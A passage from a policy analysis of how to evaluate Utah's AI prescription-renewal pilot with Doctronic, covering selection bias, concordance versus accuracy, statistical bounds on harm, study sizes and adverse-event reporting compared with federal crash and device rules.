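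An energy report is very different from a prescribing AI, so we can't use these numbers to estimate how large the bias in Utah will be. But the Opower predictions failed even though they were based on ten early sites with randomized control groups. The Utah pilot covers one state, and Doctronic's agreement doesn't require a control group.

### Extra effort in China's policy trials

A pilot can mislead if it runs in an atypical place, or if people work harder during the test than they will afterwards. Wang and Yang (2021) measured both problems in *Policy Experimentation in China*. They used 19,812 government documents to build a database of 633 policy experiments that China's central ministries began between 1980 and 2020. In each experiment, a ministry tried a policy in some places before deciding whether to apply it nationally.

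More than 80% of the experiments took place in localities that were richer than those left out. Political incentives explained nearly half of this pattern. Local politicians with more to gain from a promotion were more likely to take part, and patronage ties affected which localities ministers chose.

Wang and Yang then compared changes in local government spending across places and policy areas. During an experiment, local governments spent almost 5% more on the policy area being tested, especially where politicians had strong career incentives. This extra spending did not appear when the policy went national.

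The central government did not fully correct for any of this. It was more likely to adopt a policy nationally if the test sites were better off, or if local governments had received a land revenue windfall unrelated to the policy's merits during the experiment. After national adoption, places that resembled the test sites benefited substantially more than others.

The people running Utah's pilot also put unusual effort into it. Doctronic's physicians review every renewal, the office meets with the company monthly, and the company knows that other states are watching. The office could hardly hold monthly meetings with 50 companies. If it published the hours that physicians and officials spend per 1,000 renewals, lawmakers could judge whether a permanent program could maintain the same supervision.

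China's experience may not transfer well to American states. Wang and Yang contrast their results with research by Stefano DellaVigna and Woojin Kim, who found only limited positive selection among the US states that lead in adopting new policies. Wang and Yang also cite work that found limited site selection bias in experiments on microcredit and cash transfers, so selection bias is not inevitable. But DellaVigna and Kim studied states adopting policies, whereas a company seeking a sandbox can choose the state that suits it best.

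Selective publication can also exaggerate results. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, compared nudge trials in academic journals with 126 trials by two large "nudge units", government teams that run such programs at scale. The published nudges raised the share of people taking the desired action by 8.7 percentage points on average, against 1.4 points for the government trials. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication of successful trials, made worse by small samples, rather than to nudges working less well at scale. States could create the same problem by publicizing successful AI pilots and letting the others expire without reporting their results.

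### Remedies and what they cost

The easiest remedy is to publish how many companies and patients drop out at each stage. In an invented example, 1,600 people start a renewal, 300 fail the identity or label check, 300 more leave during the questions, and 1,000 get a decision. If the AI approves 720, it has approved only 45% of the people who started. Doctronic must report accepted and denied requests to the state each month, but the agreement doesn't expressly require a count of people who left before a decision.

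In *Understanding Utah's AI Sandbox*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy promises to publish what it finds, but its minimum requirements for companies' public reports do not include drop-out counts. The office treats Doctronic's application as a protected record, but it could still publish how many companies applied, withdrew or failed to qualify. These counts would take little effort to publish and would reveal possible selection, though they would not correct it.

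For escalated cases, the company could have the AI record the decision it would have made, then have a physician decide without seeing it. Comparing the two decisions would show how the AI performs on the cases it now escalates, before anyone loosens its settings. Physicians already handle these cases, so the extra cost is mostly software and record-keeping. In some cases, though, the AI will have stopped asking questions early and will have too little information for a fair test.

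A state could recruit places and patients that would not volunteer, such as a rural clinic with few staff or a practice with many older patients. Allcott recommends working harder to recruit reluctant partners because they may differ in ways that researchers cannot measure. But variety alone is not enough, since Opower's first ten sites already differed in potentially relevant ways. Reluctant sites also need money and help to take part, and too much help would recreate the extra effort that Wang and Yang found in China.

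**Randomizing the order of rollout.** The state could list the counties where it might eventually allow the service and draw lots to decide which start first. The early counties would then be a random sample of the list, and the later ones would serve as a comparison until they started. Drawing separately from rural and urban counties would put both kinds in the first group. The Utah Legislature's Act already lets an agreement limit a pilot by place and type of user, so a randomized rollout would probably not need new legislation.

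The lottery's main drawback is delay for patients in the later counties. The company also could not choose to start where it expected the most customers, and it would have to enforce county boundaries on a website. Low use would make any effect hard to detect. If 2% of eligible patients in a county used the service and each missed 7 fewer days of medication a year (both invented figures), the average for all eligible patients in the county would fall by only 0.14 days. The lottery would cover only Utah's counties and the companies already in the program, so it would not correct for the selection of states or companies.

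**Weighting.** An evaluator can give more weight to groups that the pilot underrepresents. Each group's weight is its share of the target population divided by its share of the pilot. Suppose patients taking five or more drugs make up 10% of the pilot's renewals and have a 3% error rate, while everyone else has a 1% error rate. The pilot's overall rate is 1.2%. If these patients would make up 40% of renewals under the new law, the weighted rate is 1.8%. (These figures are also invented.)

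Weighting is easy, but in a pilot with 1,000 renewals, the 3% figure would be based on only three errors, and one more or fewer would change the weighted estimate by 0.4 percentage points. Weighting also cannot adjust for traits nobody recorded or groups that never entered the pilot, and in Allcott's study the reweighted prediction was still 0.41 points too high. Applying Utah's results to the whole country would require a much larger adjustment.

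### When a volunteer state is the right place to start

Despite these biases, a volunteer state is often the right place for a first safety test. If an AI might hurt people, it makes sense to try it first where officials understand it, the company is capable, and someone can stop it quickly. Allcott makes a similar point about the Opower utilities. Starting with the most responsive customers biased the results, but it was reasonable because it got the most from a limited budget when nobody yet knew how well the program worked.

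A first test in favorable conditions is most informative when the AI fails. If it makes dangerous mistakes with careful supervision and patients who answer its questions well, there is little reason to expect better results elsewhere. Success is weaker evidence, because the favorable conditions may have contributed to it. This reasoning assumes that the volunteer site is easier than other places. If Utah's users turn out to be unusually high-risk patients with no regular doctor, a poor result might be due more to their circumstances than to the AI.

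The argument holds when the state uses the first pilot only to decide whether a wider one is safe enough to run. The first pilot must also include some of the cases most likely to cause serious harm, with physicians checking them before any patient gets the drug. A pilot that leaves those cases out may go well without testing the main danger.

The argument no longer holds once the state proposes a general rule, because the state then needs evidence about ordinary companies, ordinary supervision and patients who did not volunteer. If Utah wants to let AI renew prescriptions statewide, it should extend the test to those patients while it can still end the agreement.

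## Choosing the measure, the comparison and the number of cases

A pilot's evaluator has to decide what to count, what to compare it with, and how many cases are enough. Utah's first results for Doctronic, published in May 2026, mostly report concordance, the share of cases in which a human reviewer agrees with the AI's decision. Concordance helps a company find faults in a new system, but it cannot show that the AI is right or that patients are better off.

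### Five measures, from weak to strong

The table ranks the measures that a prescribing pilot could use, with the renewal of a blood-pressure drug as the example.

| Measure | A good result | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Technical completion | The prescription reached the pharmacy | Whether the patient should have had it |
| Concordance | A physician agreed with the renewal | Mistakes that the physician shares with the AI |
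| Errors graded by severity | Few wrong renewals, and no dangerous ones | Errors that nobody noticed |
| Patient outcomes | The patient's blood pressure stayed under control | Whether it would have done so anyway |
| Outcomes against a comparator | Control was better than in similar patients under ordinary care | Rare harms, unless the pilot is very large |

Stronger measures generally take longer and cost more. A pharmacy can confirm a prescription within seconds, but a stroke caused by poorly controlled blood pressure may come years later. Pilots therefore need some weak measures early on. For example, the company can learn within hours, from a sudden drop in technical completion, that its link to pharmacies has broken.

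Doctronic's agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy relies heavily on the weak measures. The benchmarks for the first phase are technical completion, concordance, and the share of eligible requests that the AI approves. Later phases add the time each renewal takes, how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician, and a Net Promoter Score, which surveys how willing customers are to recommend a service. Clinical outcomes appear only in a yearly review, and the agreement doesn't specify which ones.

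The approval rate is a poor benchmark because it can rise either when the AI gets better at recognizing safe renewals or when it gets careless.

The agreement also lacks pass marks, such as a minimum concordance rate. *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026) criticized letting companies define their own benchmarks and then persuade regulators that these are adequate. Even a regulator with no stake in the outcome will find it hard to choose a fair threshold after seeing the results. The office could write down the lowest acceptable concordance and the most serious acceptable error for each group of drugs before the first patient enrolls.

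Agreement with clinicians also helped Doctronic get the pilot. Its proposal cited a company study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, in which the AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases and its treatment plan was consistent with the clinician's in 99.2%. According to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), these figures impressed Utah's Department of Commerce. But diagnosing a new complaint is a different task from noticing that a long-standing prescription has become unsafe.

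The same study illustrates another fault of concordance, which is that it counts every disagreement as an AI error, even when the AI did better. When experts examined the cases in which the diagnoses differed, they judged the AI's performance superior in 36.1% of them.

### Utah's first five months

The results below come from Fierce Healthcare and from TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The percentages are easy to misread because they have different denominators.

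| Result | Share | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 72% | All cases |
| First physician agreed | 91% | Recommended renewals |
| First or second physician agreed | 97% | Recommended renewals |
| AI escalated to a physician | 28% | All cases |
| Physician agreed with the escalation | 69% | Escalated cases |
| Physician found the escalation overly cautious | 31% | Escalated cases |

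Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews. In the 9% of recommended renewals that the first physician did not accept, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. This is a milder objection than finding the renewal wrong, but the physician still would not have signed the prescription as it stood.

Neither account gives the number of cases, and Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. The pilot was still in its first phase, which the signed agreement limits to 250 patients, so the total may have been only a few hundred renewals. If the AI had recommended 200 renewals, an observed rate of 91% would be compatible with a true rate between about 86% and 94%. With 1,000 recommendations, the range would narrow to about 89% to 93%.

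Based on these percentages, physicians agreed with the AI on an estimated 85% of all requests. Out of 1,000 requests, they would agree with about 655 of the 720 recommended renewals on first reading and about 193 of the 280 escalations, for a total of about 848.

A program that renewed every request would also have done fairly well on this test, matching the physicians in about 742 cases out of 1,000, or 74%. The physicians were content to renew in the 655 cases above and in the roughly 87 that they thought the AI had escalated unnecessarily.

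Cohen's kappa is a standard way of correcting for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if the AI and the physicians had each renewed the same share of cases as they actually did, but picked those cases at random. With pₒ at 0.85 and pₑ at 0.61, kappa is about 0.61, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This is respectable for a new system, but much less striking than 91% or 97%.

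Kappa still treats all disagreements alike. An unnecessary escalation usually takes some of the patient's time, while a wrong renewal can put them in the hospital. Doctronic graded its disputed cases on a published scale of medical risk, which gives the state some evidence of how serious the disagreements were. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said all the reported cases fell between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk". This is the most reassuring of the early results, and graded risk is a better measure than concordance. But the company did the grading, and only for cases in which a physician had already disagreed with the AI.

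### Why 97% is not an accuracy rate

The 97% figure counts a renewal as appropriate if either of two physicians agreed with it, but the second physician read only the disputed cases. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes the same procedure of sending only disagreements to further review.

Suppose the AI recommends 200 renewals. The first physician agrees with 182 of them, or 91%, and asks for more information on the other 18. A second physician reads only those 18 and clears 12, which brings the total to 194, or 97%. Because nobody read the 182 a second time, the second review could raise the rate but not lower it.

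The first physician objected to 12 renewals that the second accepted. If the two physicians are interchangeable, the second, reading all 200, would probably have objected to about 12 that the first accepted.

| | Second physician agrees | Second physician objects |
|---|---|---|
| **First physician agrees** | 170 | 12 |
| **First physician objects** | 12 | 6 |

On these figures, 97% of the renewals are acceptable to at least one physician, but only 85% are acceptable to both. A state that wanted a cautious safety test would use the 85% figure.

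The second physicians also answered a narrower question, which was whether the renewal was appropriate given the information the AI had gathered. The first physicians had objected that this information was not enough. A physician who wants a kidney test and one who would renew without it may both be acting reasonably, and only the test result would show which was right about the patient.

Another problem is that reviewers may defer to the AI. In a letter to Utah's medical board, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine specialists, warned of "automation bias", clinicians' tendency to trust a computer's recommendation too much. A physician who has just read 50 sensible recommendations will probably read the next one less carefully. If the AI wrongly recommends 10 renewals out of 200 and the reviewers notice only 6 of the errors, concordance will be 97%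 even though the AI was right in only 95% of cases.

The office can measure how often reviewers catch faults by adding fictional cases with known faults to the review queue. One case might describe a patient who has started a drug that interacts with the one up for renewal. Suppose reviewers catch 16 of 20 planted faults, or 80%. If they find 12 faulty renewals among the real cases, the true number is probably closer to 15. The test puts no patient at risk and also shows whether reviewers become less careful over time.

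The last problem is that the reviewers depend on the AI for their facts, which more careful reading would not solve. If the AI fails to ask a patient about fainting, its notes describe a patient with no such symptom, and ten physicians reading them could all approve a renewal that none of them would have approved in person. To check for this, the state could have a pharmacist call 100 randomly chosen patients and take their histories again without seeing the AI's notes. At 20 minutes a call, this would take about 33 hours.

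Utah responds to doubts about concordance by noting that physicians also disagree with one another. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI "as often as they agree with each other". The 200-case example fits that claim. The two physicians would agree with each other in 176 cases (170 accepted by both and 6 questioned by both), or 88%, while the first physician would agree with the AI in 91%.

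This is a fair answer to anyone who reads 91% agreement as a 9% error rate, but it doesn't establish that the AI is as good as a physician. If the reviewers had all seen the AI's recommendation, deference to it would raise their agreement with one another as well as with the AI. The comparison also ignores how serious each disagreement is. An AI that matched physicians on 199 of 200 cases would have excellent concordance even if, in the remaining case, it renewed a blood thinner for a patient with internal bleeding.

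The American College of Physicians recommended measuring whether the system misses clinically significant problems, contributes to medication errors, wrongly approves or denies refills, or affects underserved groups differently. Each of these measures requires someone to determine the right answer independently of the AI. Utah has moved partway toward this. The presentation listed outside validation of the reported data and an independent evaluation, and *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reported in October that the new pilots would include outside evaluators. Checking the company's counts is useful, but the evaluators will learn much more if they can judge a random sample of cases themselves.

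### What to compare the AI with

Even a perfectly measured error rate needs a baseline for comparison. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy compared the AI with ordinary refill practice, but acknowledged that precise national data on how closely clinicians review each refill are limited. The state is therefore defending the AI by comparing it with a poorly measured baseline.

Utah could measure that standard itself. An evaluator would collect 300 renewals issued by Utah clinics and 300 recommended by the AI, rewrite them in a common format that hides who made each one, and ask outside physicians and pharmacists to grade the errors. Graders with access to the patients' full records would also catch errors caused by missing information. The study would take months, and it would show whether the AI makes fewer or less serious mistakes than the clinicians it might replace.

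For the benefits that Utah hopes for, the most practical outcome to measure is whether patients have their medicine. Researchers often use pharmacy records to calculate the proportion of days covered, which is the share of days in a period on which the patient had a supply. A patient who collects 300 days' worth of tablets over a year scores 82%. The measure doesn't show whether the patient took the tablets, but it is cheap and doesn't depend on anyone's memory.

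An evaluator can compare that outcome with ordinary care in several ways. The cheapest is a historical comparison of the same patients before and after they join, but it is also the most likely to overstate the AI's benefit. People tend to look for a renewal service when they have run out of medicine, so the months before they join are often unusually bad. Someone who normally misses 5 days of medicine a quarter might join after a quarter in which they missed 12. If the next quarter is normal, the record shows a 7-day improvement that would have happened anyway, an effect called regression to the mean.

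A parallel comparison follows similar patients in ordinary care over the same months. A fair comparison starts both groups at the same point, such as the day their last authorized refill runs out. The evaluator can also subtract each group's earlier record from its later one and compare the changes, a method called difference-in-differences. If missed days fall from 12 to 5 among pilot patients and from 9 to 6 among comparison patients, the estimated effect is 7 − 3, or 4 fewer missed days. This relies on the assumption that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the AI, which is doubtful if the people who chose the AI were more determined to get their medicine.

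Randomized assignment avoids that assumption. Doctronic's website could hold a lottery among eligible applicants, giving some the AI immediately and having the rest renew prescriptions their usual way for three months before getting access. The two groups would then differ only by chance. The evaluator has to count everyone in their assigned group, including those who give up halfway through the questions, because dropping them would reintroduce self-selection. The result would still apply only to people who seek out the service. Some patients would resent being turned away, and the study would probably need approval from a research ethics board.

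Randomization would be especially useful in the second phase, when physicians stop checking renewals beforehand. The company could randomly select half of the AI's approvals for a physician to check first. Every patient would use the same website and answer the same questions, so any difference in wrong renewals reaching patients would be due to the prior check. A comparison with ordinary care would not isolate the effect of that check, which is the safeguard Utah is considering removing.

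A stepped rollout, in which a lottery decides which places start first, would suit clinics better than counties, because few eligible patients in a county might use the website. If Intermountain Health or University of Utah Health tried the AI in 20 clinics, five could start every three months, and the evaluator would compare clinics that had started with those still waiting. Because more clinics would be using the AI toward the end, the analysis would have to account for changes over the year that were unrelated to it. But the rollout would include patients who would never have looked for a renewal website, including many of those least likely to volunteer.

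The office is too small to run trials for every pilot. In its presentation to the medical board, it asked for help evaluating about 40 new proposals. It could reasonably manage a parallel comparison using pharmacy records, if the companies and data holders cooperate. It could also require randomization in an agreement, let the company's software do the assignment, and have a university analyze the results. The state's advisory group on healthcare AI already includes a professor of population health sciences at the University of Utah. A stepped rollout needs a health system willing to run it, and a historical comparison misleads too easily to be used alone.

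### What a record without harm can show

About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents. The more renewals the pilot had handled by then, the more reassuring this is.

Let p be the true chance that a renewal causes serious harm, and let n be the number of renewals. If the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no harm at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

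(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, or about 1 in 83, after 250 renewals without serious harm. After 1,000, it could still be as high as 0.3%, or 1 in 333. If Utah allowed 100,000 AI renewals a year (an invented figure), a rate of 0.3% would mean 300 serious harms a year.

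The bound is much looser for an individual group of drugs. The table again assumes that blood thinners make up 2% of renewals.

| Renewals without serious harm | Number | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Blood thinners among 250 mixed renewals | 5 | 45% |
| Blood thinners among 1,000 mixed renewals | 20 | 14% |
| One medication group under Utah's current rule | 250 | 1.2% |
| Nine such groups combined | 2,250 | 0.13% |

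(The first two rows use the exact equation, because 3/n is a poor approximation for such small numbers.)

Utah's switch to counting each medication group separately therefore made a large difference, but a bound of 1.2% is still weak evidence when the drug can cause fatal bleeding. The combined figure of 0.13%, though far lower, would be the wrong one to use when deciding about blood thinners.

With more groups, it is also more likely that at least one will have a clean record by luck. If all nine had a true harm rate of 1.2%, each would have about a 5% chance of a clean record, and the chance that at least one did would be 37%. To lower that chance to 5%, the state would need about 430 cases in each group instead of 250.

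The rule of three also assumes that the state learns of every harm. If the state learns of only half, the bound doubles to 6/n, or 2.4% after 250 cases. Repeat patients also weaken the evidence, because four renewals for one patient are not four independent tests. During the first phase, a bound for the AI alone must include the dangerous renewals that a physician stopped.

The upper bound is about 4.7/n after one harm and about 6.3/n after two. A single serious harm in 250 cases would therefore raise the bound from 1.2% to 1.9%.

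A smaller review sample has a similar effect. The signed agreement sets out a full review of 1,000 patients in the second phase, but Fierce Healthcare describes a check of 10% of cases. With one renewal per patient, finding no dangerous renewals would put the upper bound on their rate at 0.3% after a full review and 3% after a 10% check.

### How many patients a comparison needs

Showing that the AI is safer than ordinary care takes many more cases than putting a ceiling on its harm rate. Suppose that 1% of patients suffer serious harm under ordinary care and 0.5% do with the AI. A common standard is to enroll enough patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the study's power) while accepting a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists. The number needed in each group is approximately:

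n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false finding, and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With p₁ = 0.01 and p₂ = 0.005, the part in square brackets is 0.014875 and the squared difference is 0.000025. The formula gives about 4,700 patients in each group, or 9,400 altogether. Even then, the evaluator would expect only about 47 harms in one group and 23 in the other.

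The first two phases of Doctronic's agreement cover 1,250 patients. If the state had split them evenly between the AI and ordinary care, the study would have had roughly a one-in-six chance of detecting this difference. The result would probably have been "no significant difference" even if the AI had halved or doubled the harm rate.

Utah may need to show only that the AI isn't much worse, not that it is safer. The state would then have to choose a margin, the largest increase in harm it would accept in return for easier access. If the true rate of harm is 0.5% in both groups and the margin is half a percentage point, the study needs about 3,100 patients in each group. Choosing the margin is as much a political decision as a statistical one, because it weighs extra injuries against faster renewals.

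More common events need far smaller studies, as the table shows. All the rates are invented.

| Outcome | Ordinary care | With the AI | Patients per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious harm | 1% | 0.5% | About 4,700 |
| Wrong renewals | 4% | 2% | About 1,100 |
| Days without medicine per year | 10 | 7 | About 700 |

The last row assumes that the number of missed days varies widely between patients, with a standard deviation of 20. It also assumes a modest improvement, because Pavelle claimed to Fierce Healthcare that difficulty getting the prescription, including its cost, accounts for about 30% of the problem of patients not taking their medicine. If the company's figure is right, a perfect renewal service could reduce missed days from 10 to 7 at best. A study designed to detect a drop from 10 days to 3 would need only about 130 patients per group, but it would probably miss a drop to 7.

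A stepped rollout needs more patients, because people at the same clinic tend to be alike. A rough correction multiplies the sample by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients per clinic and ρ is the share of the variation that lies between clinics. With 50 patients per clinic and ρ at 0.02, the required sample almost doubles.

A pilot of Doctronic's size could therefore test whether patients miss fewer days of medicine, and perhaps whether the AI makes fewer wrong renewals, but it cannot compare rates of rare harm. The state could come closer to comparing those rates by pooling results from Doctronic, Legion Health and August AI, which all have agreements to renew existing prescriptions. Pooling works only if the three companies define and look for harm in the same way. The easiest time to write a common definition into the agreements with Legion and August AI would be before either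 pilot enrolls its first patient.

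## Reporting harm during the pilot

About three months into the Doctronic pilot, Utah had received no reports of serious incidents. That would happen if the pilot was safe, but also if it caused harm that nobody connected to the AI. How strongly the lack of reports suggests safety depends on the system for reporting adverse events. An adverse event is harm, or an occurrence that could have caused harm, during use of the AI, whether or not the AI caused it.

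### How a harm can go unreported

Suppose the AI renews apixaban, a blood thinner, for 90 days for a patient whose kidney function is slowly declining. The patient feels well and has had no recent blood test. Seven weeks later, they arrive at an emergency department with internal bleeding. The staff treat the bleeding, stop the drug and perhaps write to the family doctor, but they have little reason to call Doctronic. The company must tell pharmacists that an AI issued the renewal, but the hospital may see only the name of the physician on the prescription.

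Even a doctor who knew about the AI might not suspect it when a patient bleeds, because apixaban can cause bleeding even when the renewal was correct. Many doctors probably don't know about the pilot. According to *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026), the head of the state's medical licensing board and his colleagues learned of it from news coverage of the launch.

The patient may have little to show the hospital. Utah requires telehealth providers to keep medical records and make them available to patients, but the agreement exempts Doctronic's AI from that duty. The company logs every decision, though the hospital would have to know to ask for the log.

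The hospital will report the bleeding to Doctronic only if a doctor there suspects the drug, finds out who renewed it and contacts the company. If the chances of these steps were 50%, 30% and 20% (invented figures), the company would hear about 3% of such harms. After 250 renewals with no reports, the 95% upper bound on the true harm rate would then be about 40%, compared with 1.2% if the company heard about every harm. A rate close to 40% is implausible, but the lack of reports would do very little to rule it out.

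The company will also learn about some harms from returning patients, because the AI asks about new side effects at every renewal. The American College of Physicians told Utah's medical board that a refill request can reveal a complication from the drug. But renewal questions tend to miss the worst cases, because patients who have had a severe bleed often stop taking the drug, and those who have died do not request refills.

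### What Doctronic must report

The agreement between Doctronic and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires a monthly report that includes the number of requests accepted and denied, user complaints, trends that the company's physicians have noticed, and excerpts from a random sample of cases. Separately, Doctronic must report any complaint it receives and any "adverse health outcome resulting from a renewal" of which it "becomes aware". Within 30 days of the end of the agreement, it must submit a final report covering harm to users, complaints and lawsuits.

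The agreement does not define an adverse health outcome. The words "resulting from" also let the company decide what caused a harm before it has to report it, even though the cause is often the hardest thing to establish. The reporting duty covers only renewals. If the AI wrongly refuses to renew a blood-pressure drug and the patient has a stroke, Doctronic may not have to report the stroke unless someone complains.

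"Becomes aware" is a weak standard because it doesn't require the company to look for harm. A company that called every patient after a month would have more to report than one that waited for complaints. The agreement also sets no deadline for reporting an adverse outcome.

Utah has stricter rules for the Nolla Health and Expect Fitness pilots, which are newer and let an AI start treatment. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says these companies must report a severe adverse event, a critical system failure or a data breach within 24 hours. A report immediately pauses the AI's autonomy and returns every case to physician review. The office does not describe a similar deadline for the prescription renewal pilots. Doctronic's agreement has no 24-hour rule even for blood thinners, although the newer pilots' rule covers acne creams.

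The agreement requires only Doctronic to report harm, but other people can report it too. Before the AI discusses a prescription, the company must tell the patient how to complain to the office. Pharmacists can send a doubtful renewal to a Doctronic physician, but the agreement gives them no direct way to report to the state. A state phone number or web address attached to each AI renewal would give them one.

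Doctronic's terms of service may have discouraged complaints. In them, the company claimed that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May 2026 the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed deleting the malpractice waiver and exempting renewals in the pilot from the cap. By October the office was saying that companies in the program may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm.

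The agreement does better on the denominator, the number of decisions over which events are counted. The state can divide each month's adverse events by that month's accepted requests. Counting patients and drug groups separately would make these rates more useful.

The office says it verifies the key figures and safety figures in the reports first. It could also pick the monthly sample itself by drawing random case numbers from the company's log and requesting those conversations. Doctronic's proposal includes a second AI that reviews every patient interaction for problems. This covers far more cases than physicians could, but the second AI reads the same conversation as the first and has no information about what happened to the patient afterwards.

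Under the sandbox's general procedures, companies give the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy monthly data on adverse events and can report urgent ones at any time. But the office does not list adverse events among the minimum contents of the quarterly public reports, so a company could meet the minimum by publishing its disagreement rate without disclosing how many patients were hurt.

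The state could fix most of this without new legislation, because the agreement already lets the office request any relevant information in the monthly reports and impose additional safeguards.

### What Utah has disclosed

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received two monthly reports when it announced that it had no reports of serious incidents from Doctronic or the public. The public had sent the office some customer support questions, which it passed to Doctronic. The company gave disputed cases mild risk grades, but those grades do not show what later happened to patients whose renewals went through.

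An outside team also tried to make the system misbehave, which is called red teaming, and found potential vulnerabilities under adversarial use. The office concluded that the safeguards substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users, and that hard stops prevent the AI from dispensing controlled substances without authorization. It is reasonable to separate typical from adversarial use, since people have less reason to trick an AI that cannot supply addictive drugs. But some patients fall between the two, such as someone who has run out of tablets and may leave out a symptom to avoid being sent to a doctor. A reporting system should record how often that happens.

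The independent review of Doctronic's data had begun by August, according to Fierce Healthcare, but the latest published results were still from May. Doctronic told the Associated Press in July that it planned to publish peer-reviewed studies later in the year. The office's October FAQ contains no updated count of incidents.

### How federal agencies collect reports

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's Standing General Order, issued in 2021, requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems and some driver-assistance systems. A company must report a crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it, regardless of who was at fault. This avoids the problem with the phrase "resulting from", because it is much easier to check when the system was on than whether it caused the crash.

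Under an amendment that took effect in June 2025, companies have five days, up from one, to report the most serious crashes, such as those that kill someone, send someone to the hospital or set off an airbag. They report less serious driverless crashes monthly, if the property damage is likely to exceed $1,000. The order defines notice of a crash broadly, so a news story, a customer's complaint or a lawsuit can start the reporting period.

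The order's main weakness is that it does not require companies to report mileage. If one company reports 40 crashes and another reports 10, the first may be more dangerous, or it may have driven ten times as far. The agency warns users that the counts are not adjusted for exposure and that companies differ in how they learn about crashes. A company whose cars automatically transmit crash data will learn of crashes that a company relying on customer complaints would never hear about.

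The Food and Drug Administration relies partly on hospitals to report harm from medical devices. A manufacturer normally has 30 days to report a death or serious injury that its device may have caused or contributed to, or a malfunction that would be likely to cause such harm if it happened again. The deadline drops to five working days when urgent action is needed to protect the public. Hospitals must report deaths to the agency and the manufacturer within ten working days, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, but doctors' offices don't have to report either.

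These rules make "becomes aware" a much stronger standard than it is in Utah. A manufacturer is generally considered aware of an event once any of its employees is, and it must then investigate and ask whoever reported it for more information. The manufacturer doesn't need proof to report an event, because "may have caused or contributed to" is enough.

| | Doctronic agreement | Federal crash order | Federal device rules |
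|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Complaint, or harm "resulting from" a renewal | Qualifying crash within 30 seconds of system use | Death, serious injury or dangerous malfunction |
| Deadline for serious events | None stated | 5 days | Usually 30 days for manufacturers |
| Who must report | Company | Companies that make or operate the vehicles or systems | Manufacturers, importers and hospitals |
| Denominator | Monthly requests | None | None |

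Many harms go unreported even when the law requires reporting. In 1986 the General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, found that the FDA heard about fewer than 1% of device problems in hospitals and was less likely to hear about the more serious ones. Congress began requiring hospitals to report in 1990, so the figure may well be higher now. Drug reactions are closer to the harm that a wrong renewal would cause. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies and found that a median of 94% of reactions went unreported. Doctronic would have to catch a far larger share of harms than ordinary drug monitoring does for its lack of reports to be strong evidence of safety.

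Utah also can't rely on the FDA to collect these reports. Doctronic's executives consider the AI part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and they would not tell Perrone whether they had asked for the FDA's permission. An FDA spokesperson said the agency had not authorized any AI chatbot.

Utah could combine the crash order's time window with the FDA's duty to investigate. Doctronic would report any death or hospital admission it learned of, whatever the apparent cause, if it occurred while the renewed supply lasted or within 30 days afterwards. It would report deaths and life-threatening events within 24 hours and other admissions within five days. Each report would go to the office and the licensing division at the same time, and would include the drug's name, the model version and the decision log.

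Many of these events would have nothing to do with the AI. If 3% of patients were hospitalized during the window (an invented figure), a month with 1,000 patients would eventually lead to about 30 reports, or fewer if the company didn't learn of every case. A clinician could sort that many in a few days. The rate would matter more than any single case, so the state would also need to know how often similar patients are hospitalized under ordinary care.

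### What a 10% sample misses

In the pilot's final phase, physicians will review only 5% to 10% of renewals. Suppose the AI handles 1,000 renewals a month and makes one serious error per 1,000. Physicians review a random 10%, or 100 cases.

Each month's error has a 10% chance of being in the sample:

1,000 × 0.001 × 0.10 = 0.1 errors caught per month

The sample therefore catches an average of one serious error every ten months. The other nine errors in that time go unseen unless a patient, pharmacist or clinic reports them. With exactly one error a month, the chance of catching none in a year is 0.9¹², or about 28%. With a 5% sample, the agreement's minimum, the chance is 54%. The 10% sample would have to run for 29 months to have a 95% chance of catching at least one error, but the agreement's term is 12 months.

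This assumes the physician notices every error in the sample. If the physician catches 80% of them, the average wait rises from 10 months to 12.5. Because the review comes after the prescription has gone to the pharmacy, the patient may have finished the tablets before the error is caught.

A larger sample would help, and so would a better choice of cases. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 monthly renewals are for higher-risk drugs such as blood thinners and steroids, and that these account for 80% of the serious errors. With the same 100 reviews, physicians could check 80 of those renewals and 20 of the other 900. They would catch about 0.64 serious errors a month, or one every six to seven weeks.

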